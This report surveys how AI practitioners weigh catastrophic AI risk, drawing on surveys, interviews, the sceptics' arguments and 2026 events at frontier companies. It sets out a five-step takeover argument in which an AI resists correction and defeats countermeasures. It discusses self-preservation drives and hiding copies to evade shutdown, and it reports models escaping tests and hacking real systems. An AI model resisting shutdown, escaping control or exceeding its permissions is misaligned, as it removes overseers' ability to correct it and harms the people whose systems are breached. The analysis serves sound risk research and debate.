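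Practitioners more often doubt extreme risk than deny it. In 2023, 42% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, including those who gave them no chance, and 62% put it below 10%. Whether an engineer who gives catastrophe a 4% chance is discounting it is partly subjective. Few people would board an aircraft with a 4% chance of crashing, but someone who has just heard that AI will almost certainly kill everyone would find 4% reassuring.

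Many researchers think that other people's fears about AI come from misunderstanding it. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far concern about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of the whole sample gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, some people must hold both views. The two can be consistent, since a researcher may believe that advanced AI could end badly and also that most people who say so misunderstand how it works.

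Practitioners most often discount extreme risk by ranking it below other problems. In a survey, Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half of respondents (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

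In the same survey, however, 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined safety research as any work mainly intended to reduce AI's risks, so some of these respondents may have wanted more research on bias or reliability. Even so, the result suggests that most respondents took AI's dangers seriously.

### What newer surveys add

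The two large surveys are now old for a field that changes so quickly. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Researchers' expectations can also shift a lot in a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they saw even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, yet the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

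More recent surveys mostly cover specialists in AI's risks or its future. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society between September and November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates from a standing panel of AI experts, made in May and June 2026. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk polled people who planned to attend, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. The estimates vary widely, partly because each group considered a different disaster.

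| Survey | What counted as a catastrophe | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | Median of 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for each of 18 types of risk, out of 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years | 2100 | Median of 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
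| Summit poll | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median of 25% |

The high figures from Saeri and colleagues include disasters from which humanity would recover, such as a loss of $100 billion, so they don't mean that experts have become far more worried about extinction. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion over five years. The estimates also assume that companies and governments take no additional measures against AI's risks. With practical and affordable measures, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five.

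The choice of experts also affects the estimates. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, and some nominated themselves. Each estimated the severity only of risks they knew about, which may be the ones they worry about most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problems with both how experts were selected and which risks they rated. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it doesn't make risk specialists representative of people who build AI.

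The study does provide another example of a gap between how severe people think a risk is and how readily they name it. Each expert could pick the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use was the eighth most common choice out of 24, although it ranked only twentieth for severity. Weapons and cyberattacks, which also ranked high for severity, were the most common choice, but only 27% of the experts picked them. If specialists who can choose three risks from a list agree this little, it is not surprising that no worry dominated when O'Donovan's respondents could name only one.

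The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher threshold for catastrophe, and its experts' estimates depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Two engineers could therefore agree on how dangerous such a system would be and still give very different estimates, because one of them doesn't expect anyone to build it soon.

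The same experts were more pessimistic than the public about smaller disasters. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62%, compared with the public's 35%. Experts therefore don't seem to play down serious harm in general, though many think it would fall far short of ending humanity.

The institute has had its own trouble with wording. For an earlier report, panel members predicted which scenario the panel would later judge the best match for reality. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal criticised how the institute had presented these predictions, and the institute revised the report. A commenter on the post argues that the survey's "slow" scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, which could have influenced people's answers. The mistake concerned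 forecasts of progress, not catastrophe, but any estimate that depends on a scenario is hard to interpret if the scenario is unclear.

The 25% from the summit poll is the least representative figure, since few people attend a summit on existential risk unless they think the risk is substantial. Nobody in the published data gave less than 5%. The question covered catastrophes from any cause, so the figure includes nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant, and one put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance that people would permanently lose power. Even in this group, people didn't always give top priority to a risk they considered high. On average, respondents very slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to the risk of a misaligned AI taking over, and strongly favoured devoting more to the risk of people using AI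 to seize power.

Support for slowing AI down may have grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. The newer figure comes without the sample, response rate or question wording, so it can't establish that opinion has changed. Even a majority who favour slowing down might not fear extinction, because researchers could want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections.

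## What reasons do sceptical practitioners give, and how well do they hold up?

Practitioners who set extreme risk aside usually give one of five reasons: AI capable of a catastrophe is far off, people could correct it or switch it off, nobody has explained how the catastrophe would happen, people and institutions do the harm, or talk of extinction distracts from present problems. Recent progress has badly weakened the first. The point about people and institutions holds up best, but it mostly concerns who would cause a catastrophe and gives little reason to think that none will happen.

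### What researchers said in interviews

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, almost all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates illustrated this with an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The second argument was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

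Researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Many were probably working out their view as they talked.

Those who rejected it often expected developers to solve such problems during their normal work or catch them in testing. Some said that people don't reliably do what others want either, so a misaligned AI might be no worse than a badly behaved person. The usual objection to the idea that a system would resist being switched off was that designers wouldn't give it goals that made it resist, or that somebody would be watching. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about misuse. Those who didn't want to work on alignment often said that it wasn't their problem, much as engineers do about harms from their own products.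 These counts are rough, because one person did most of the sorting and Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed unreceptive.

Hautala and Heino (2023), in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, asked 35 practitioners in 2018 and 2019 to describe the best, worst and most likely futures. In the bleakest future, AI controls and destroys humans. On average, though, practitioners thought the likely outcome was much closer to the opposite extreme, in which people and AI live together and life stays meaningful. They were gloomiest about economic power, which they expected large corporations to mostly hold. All of them worked outside the biggest AI companies, which may have made them more suspicious of those companies. They also failed to foresee how fast AI would improve, which may partly explain why they were calm about losing control.

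Newer interviews seem to cover either project harms or the distant future, but not both with the same people. In the closest recent study, by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated everyday and catastrophic risks side by side. Because the study collected ratings from specialists, it provides little evidence about how an engineer weighs a missed deadline against an AI takeover.

### A tool or an agent?

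Field based the survey of 111 experts on 42 of Gates's transcripts. Field used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to pick out the objections interviewees had raised, then turned the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry staff (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
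| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

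The answers formed two clusters, though many respondents held a mixture of the two views. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect AI systems to have a drive for self-preservation and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

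On average, academics were only slightly less inclined than safety researchers to expect drives for self-preservation, but far more inclined to think that people could turn off a misbehaving system. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the exact gaps are unreliable. Still, many sceptics seem to accept that an AI might have a drive to keep running, but doubt that it could prevent people from turning it off.

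Field also asked how well respondents knew some terms from safety research, such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals will all seek things like resources and their own survival. In the detailed results, 21% knew this term well or fairly well and 63% had at most heard the name, although the paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it. People in the tool cluster knew these terms less well. For example, 15% of respondents familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

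Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the evidence for this is weak. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, and worried people are more likely to read about what worries them. If ignorance were the main cause, reading should have changed people's minds. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly moved, whichever passage people read.

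Longer conversations may have more effect. When Gates's team contacted the interviewees again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But those who had already heard of AI alignment were only a little more likely than others to accept the argument about designers' intentions. Knowing the literature evidently doesn't settle the question, so the sceptics' reasons deserve an answer on their merits.

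### "It is too far off"

One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another objected to forecasts that just extend a line on a graph. By that logic, the respondent said, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would eventually give transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. Every such trend must indeed stop somewhere, but that gives no reason to think the trend in AI will stop soon, and recent predictions that it would slow down have been inaccurate.

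In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Todd is a writer who had argued that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd explains that he often picked a number halfway between the faster and slower trends because he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, but extending the faster trend would have been more accurate.

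AI researchers made the worst mistake that Todd describes, which shows that expertise in AI doesn't make someone a reliable judge of what is far off. In December 2024, over 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an important open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, roughly 28 years before that date. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

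Todd's title exaggerates a little. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that one set of forecasters had been mostly right about 2025. Their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That miss matters because hacking is one of the more plausible ways for AI to do great damage soon.

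A sceptic can still argue that mathematics is a special case. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, such as a proof, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Taking over the world would presumably be very open-ended too. Sceptics can also point out that, as Todd acknowledges, AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. But these are observations about 2026, and they can't justify the confidence of those who told Gates that AGI was a century or more away.

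Even if AGI is a long way off, whether the problem can wait depends on how much time people need to prepare. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, argue that the risks of complex future systems will take longer to resolve than those of today's. The email summariser's team might fix its dropped deadlines in a week, whereas researchers have worked on alignment for years without solving it. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away could reasonably want preparations to start now.

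### "We can always switch it off"

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the idea of an AI wiping out humanity. "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" he asked, suggesting that they would then turn the computers off. Most engineers' experience supports him. If a summariser starts inventing deadlines, the team can withdraw it in an afternoon and restore the old version.

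Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss a more careful version by the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors, who argue that people would have to take several steps before AI could threaten humanity. They would have to build a superintelligence, automate the whole economy so that the system no longer needed human workers to supply its electricity and chips, and give it access to dangerous weapons. People could refuse at each step. Until the economy was fully automated, the AI would also have a good reason to keep people alive.

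Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints would probably fail. A superintelligence could hack into military networks without anyone's permission, make money on financial markets, and hide copies of itself on other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is persuasive if such a system exists, but partly because they define a superintelligence as an AI that is far better than people at almost everything, which already implies that it would be better at getting around safeguards. We therefore can't tell from it how capable a system would have to be before switching it off became difficult.

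Another of their arguments doesn't depend on superintelligence. If people build AI deeply into power grids and banks, turning it off could cause widespread disruption. An office can manage without a summariser, but a company whose agents answer its customers, pay its suppliers and book its deliveries might hesitate to stop them all when one behaves oddly.

The remaining checkpoint comes before anyone builds such a system. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful malevolent computer was "don't build one", which requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and companies have commercial reasons to play down the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and employs one of these authors,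 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and no leading company joined.

Being able to switch a system off is therefore a good reason not to fear the summariser, but this reason gets weaker as AI becomes more capable and more people depend on it. Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023, when he said that AI posed an existential risk, though he meant misuse by people, not a superintelligence.

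### "Nobody can say how it would happen"

Tim van Erven complained that the AI Impacts survey didn't specify how extinction would happen, and others say something similar about the wider debate. One of Field's respondents wrote of the passage they had read, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) calls science-fiction scenarios "a vessel for fear" that suggests no realistic policies. Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who is suing AI companies, does not think AI is safe, and he considers a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from a malicious machine.

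If a prediction of catastrophe leaves out how it would happen, no observation can count against it, and an engineer who believes it still won't know what to change. The main terms are also unclear. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about what "intelligence" and "generality" mean, even before combining them into "AGI". Swoboda and colleagues, who take extreme risk seriously, find that people on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

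Writers on extreme risk have nevertheless described a mechanism. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the usual takeover argument in roughly five steps:

1. Designers fail to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold.
2. The system pursues survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal.
3. It improves its own abilities and soon far surpasses people.
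4. People notice that something is wrong and try to correct it, and it resists.
5. It anticipates their countermeasures and wins.

Researchers can test parts of this story. They already have many examples of systems that did what their designers asked for rather than what the designers wanted. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research, which bears directly on the third step. The story can't be completely vague if well-known sceptics can test part of it. But nobody can safely test the last step, and confirming the earlier ones wouldn't establish it.

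A chain of five steps also gives sceptics a better argument than the objection that the predictions are vague. If each step had a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about an 8% chance of happening. Someone can therefore find every step fairly plausible and still think a takeover unlikely. But 8% is close to the estimate the typical researcher gave Grace and colleagues, and few people would ignore an 8% chance of catastrophe. The figure also covers only one route to catastrophe.

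The complaint about vagueness has little force against the danger of people misusing AI, which is easier to describe and requires no rogue AI. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system for designing medicines could just as easily propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Someone with bad intentions would still have to make and release the substance.

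### "People do the harm, not machines"

When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that the pressing danger was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues including the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, makes a related but broader argument. They object to building autonomous systems that outperform people, partly because doing so concentrates money and decisions in "an engineering elite", and would prefer AI that helps people cooperate.

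This view fits what practitioners see at work. A manager decides to run the summariser over a whole department's mail, and an executive decides whether anyone checks the summaries. It also fits the record of misuse, as fraud and manipulation already make up a substantial share of recorded AI incidents.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a version they call the argument from human frailty. The argument is that AI endangers humanity only when people are careless, greedy, malicious or too trusting, that society already has good reasons to reduce these failings, and that doing so would also reduce the existential risk. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying takeovers.

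They accept that much of the danger depends on human failings but reject the conclusion, because people can work on both problems and may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Laboratories might also jointly produce something dangerous even if each behaved reasonably. A defender could count this failure to coordinate as a human failing too, but if every possible disaster counts as one, the argument no longer helps people decide what to do. Reducing human failings may also be harder than it sounds, since it is difficult even to stop colleagues from clicking on suspicious links.

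This argument is also a poor reason to dismiss catastrophe, because a virus that a terrorist designs with AI could kill as many people as one that an AI designs on its own initiative. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave five dangers more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. People or institutions are central to at least four of them.

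The argument does give practitioners a reason to choose different remedies. Better alignment is meant to prevent a machine from going rogue, but a perfectly aligned AI would faithfully help a dictator. Practitioners who worry about how people will use AI will therefore want laws, competition between companies, and limits on what any one person can order a system to do. One of Field's respondents thought the real catastrophic risk was slow damage that accumulates, as fake news erodes a shared view of the world and automation increases inequality. This is close to what Kasirzadeh calls accumulative existential risk. Someone with this view rejects the takeover story but may still be very worried about humanity's future.

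### "It distracts from the harms we already have"

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in Nature have made similar criticisms. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that AGI is easy to talk about because books have supplied vivid stories, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

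In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make the public worry less about other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, recruiting 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

Each experiment had four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how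 much they would matter.

As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Judgement about immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
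|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes were increases. The sixth, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, would support the charge of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Only the increase of 0.18 was clearly significant after the correction. People also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses.

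However, the experiments don't test competition for limited resources, which is what most critics fear. A person can worry about extinction without worrying any less about fraud, but a foundation can't spend the same million pounds on both. Parliamentary time, researchers' careers and front-page space are limited in the same way. In the experiments, people read about extinction or read nothing, but a newspaper might have run that story in place of one about wrongful arrests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

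The evidence on institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk, so the veto is now a weak example. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that funders were still supporting organisations in the field. These examples show that concern about extinction didn't crowd out everything else, but not how much more governments and funders would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

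Swoboda and colleagues admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data could make a chatbot fairer without helping to prevent an AI takeover. Who sets the priorities also matters. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of extinction distract them. The paper also argues, more broadly, that both sides of the debate tend to neglect poorer countries, and that online misinformation had already done harm in places such as Kenya before today's language models existed.

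Others reject the choice between present and future harms. Price (2023), a philosopher who used to help run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* why people shouldn't care about both and about how they are connected. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should have no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks. This view is easiest to accept when the same work helps with both kinds of risk. For example, a method that stops an agent from ignoring its instructions would protect an office calendar today and might help with much more powerful systems later.

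Worry about extinction seems unlikely to be what distracts ordinary product teams from the harms they miss. Their model cards hardly ever mention extinction, so it can't be taking up space they would otherwise give to fraud or overreliance. Distraction is more plausible for governments and research funders, who have to divide a budget between extinction risk and harms like these.

### AI as normal technology

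The most developed sceptical position, set out in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), combines several of these arguments. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, not in the sense that it is unimportant. They object that both enthusiasts and pessimists treat AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, rather than as a technology that people adopt, regulate and adapt to.

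In November 2026 the two of them restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, as they launched a research organisation to pursue it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology's abilities will. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They also criticise people who stop at this point, because the obvious next question is whether trials could be faster without being less safe.

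Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and includes many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other wants to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues think this second group is right about the obstacles but too keen to keep them, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

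They agree with much of what people who worry about extreme risk say. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time and that institutions need serious reform, and they keep alignment as one part of the defence. They now mainly doubt that new abilities will change the world quickly, and that society can rely on alignment or on keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them. Because they expect such models to be widely available, they put more weight on *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and failures.

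The lack of any large effect on GDP or jobs fits this view. The rapid progress in mathematics doesn't contradict it, since a proof can be correct long before it has any practical effect. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

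A more serious difficulty is that the obstacles slow useful applications more than harmful ones. A hospital can't give patients a new drug until regulators approve it, and a cautious company may test an AI agent for a year before letting it handle payments. But a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's network doesn't need approval, and a system that had escaped its developers' control wouldn't either. Slow adoption is therefore a much better reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment than predictions of cyberattacks or engineered viruses. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why resilience matters, and they call it the most neglected of the defences. But building resilience depends on the same slow organisations that they expect to delay AI's benefits, so attackers could easily act before the defences are ready.

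## Why do many people at frontier companies take extreme risk seriously?

More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed a statement warning that AI could develop faster than people can understand or control it. A few have publicly put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI practitioners in general dismiss catastrophe, and large surveys of researchers hardly reach this group. Some employees at these companies have to test for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, so for them it is partly a practical matter. Nobody knows what share of their colleagues agree with those who have spoken out.

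### The July statement

In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It starts from the belief, common among the leading companies, that they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI will then advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They think society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

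The signatories want a slowdown to be possible in case it becomes necessary, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement also doesn't mention extinction, which was the sole subject of the 22-word statement of 2023.

Many signatories are senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed in 2023.

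The personal comments from 76 signatories show that they signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". Dawn Song of Meta pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest, and Christian Ryan of Anthropic thought the freedom and prosperity of other countries depended on American support for the effort. A signature is good evidence that someone considers loss of control a real possibility and wants a way to slow down, but it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is or whether they have extinction in mind.

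The number of signatories is also hard to interpret because the statement doesn't include how many people could have signed. The 1,171 signatories would be 23% of the people who develop models at these companies if there are 5,000 of them, or 6% if there are 20,000. Comparing the signatories with the companies' total staff would be misleading, since Google and Meta employ many people who have nothing to do with AI models.

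Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or preferred to keep quiet. Because so many executives signed, their staff probably found it easier to sign, and some may have felt pressure to. A signature from someone whose bosses have already signed is weaker evidence of conviction than a signature that puts the signer's job at risk.

### September 2026

PBS reported that over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that some of their models had escaped from a test and got into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

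On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Unlike most employees who warn about extinction, he had worked on making models more capable. On X he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million views two days later, and complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next.

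Two of Coxon's colleagues backed him almost immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising highly capable systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

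Support also came from outside the company. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The next day, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term. Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016.

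On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and called for common safety standards among democracies and, eventually, coordination with authoritarian governments. But he argued that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead.

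His rivals responded the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

At the end of the month, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video statements by current and former employees of frontier companies. According to a Reuters report on them, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more. He called this "ridiculously high".

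These people made different claims, and only two of them gave a number.

| Person | Outcome | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | AI "could kill us all" | No figure | The end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | No figure | Could be the next few years |
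| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | The very near term |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Rogue agents take over the internet | No figure | 6 to 12 months |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | At least 10% | No date reported |

The time spans are easy to confuse. Axios said the three Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline. Hubinger called Coxon correct, but his own estimate runs to 2036. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may well expect the risk to grow as AI improves, which would make the early share even smaller. Amodei's deadline is the shortest, but he was describing an enormously expensive disaster that people would survive.

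Many AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues also gave an estimate of at least 10%, but they were considering the next century or no particular period, whereas Hubinger was considering ten years.

Coxon and Marks also made claims about their colleagues, which are harder to check than their own opinions. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things to "sound sensible" in the press but admit fear in private. Marks's observation about seniority would be important if true, because it would mean the people with the most access to information are the most worried. But neither offered figures, and people tend to talk most about such things with those who share their concerns.

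### Turning a catastrophe into a test

Most product teams never have to decide whether their system could contribute to a catastrophe. Several frontier companies make this decision under a *frontier safety framework*, a public plan for handling the most severe dangers from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one example. It covers "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and works roughly like this:

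1. **Name a dangerous ability.** Anthropic lists four kinds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could use their access to carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth is automated research, particularly on AI itself.
2. **Set a threshold.** This is the level of ability at which the company thinks it needs stronger precautions.
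3. **Test for it.** Staff measure what models can do and look at other evidence, such as how they behave in use.
4. **Report the result.** Anthropic publishes risk reports that describe its models' abilities and its precautions, with some passages removed, and aims to have outsiders review them.

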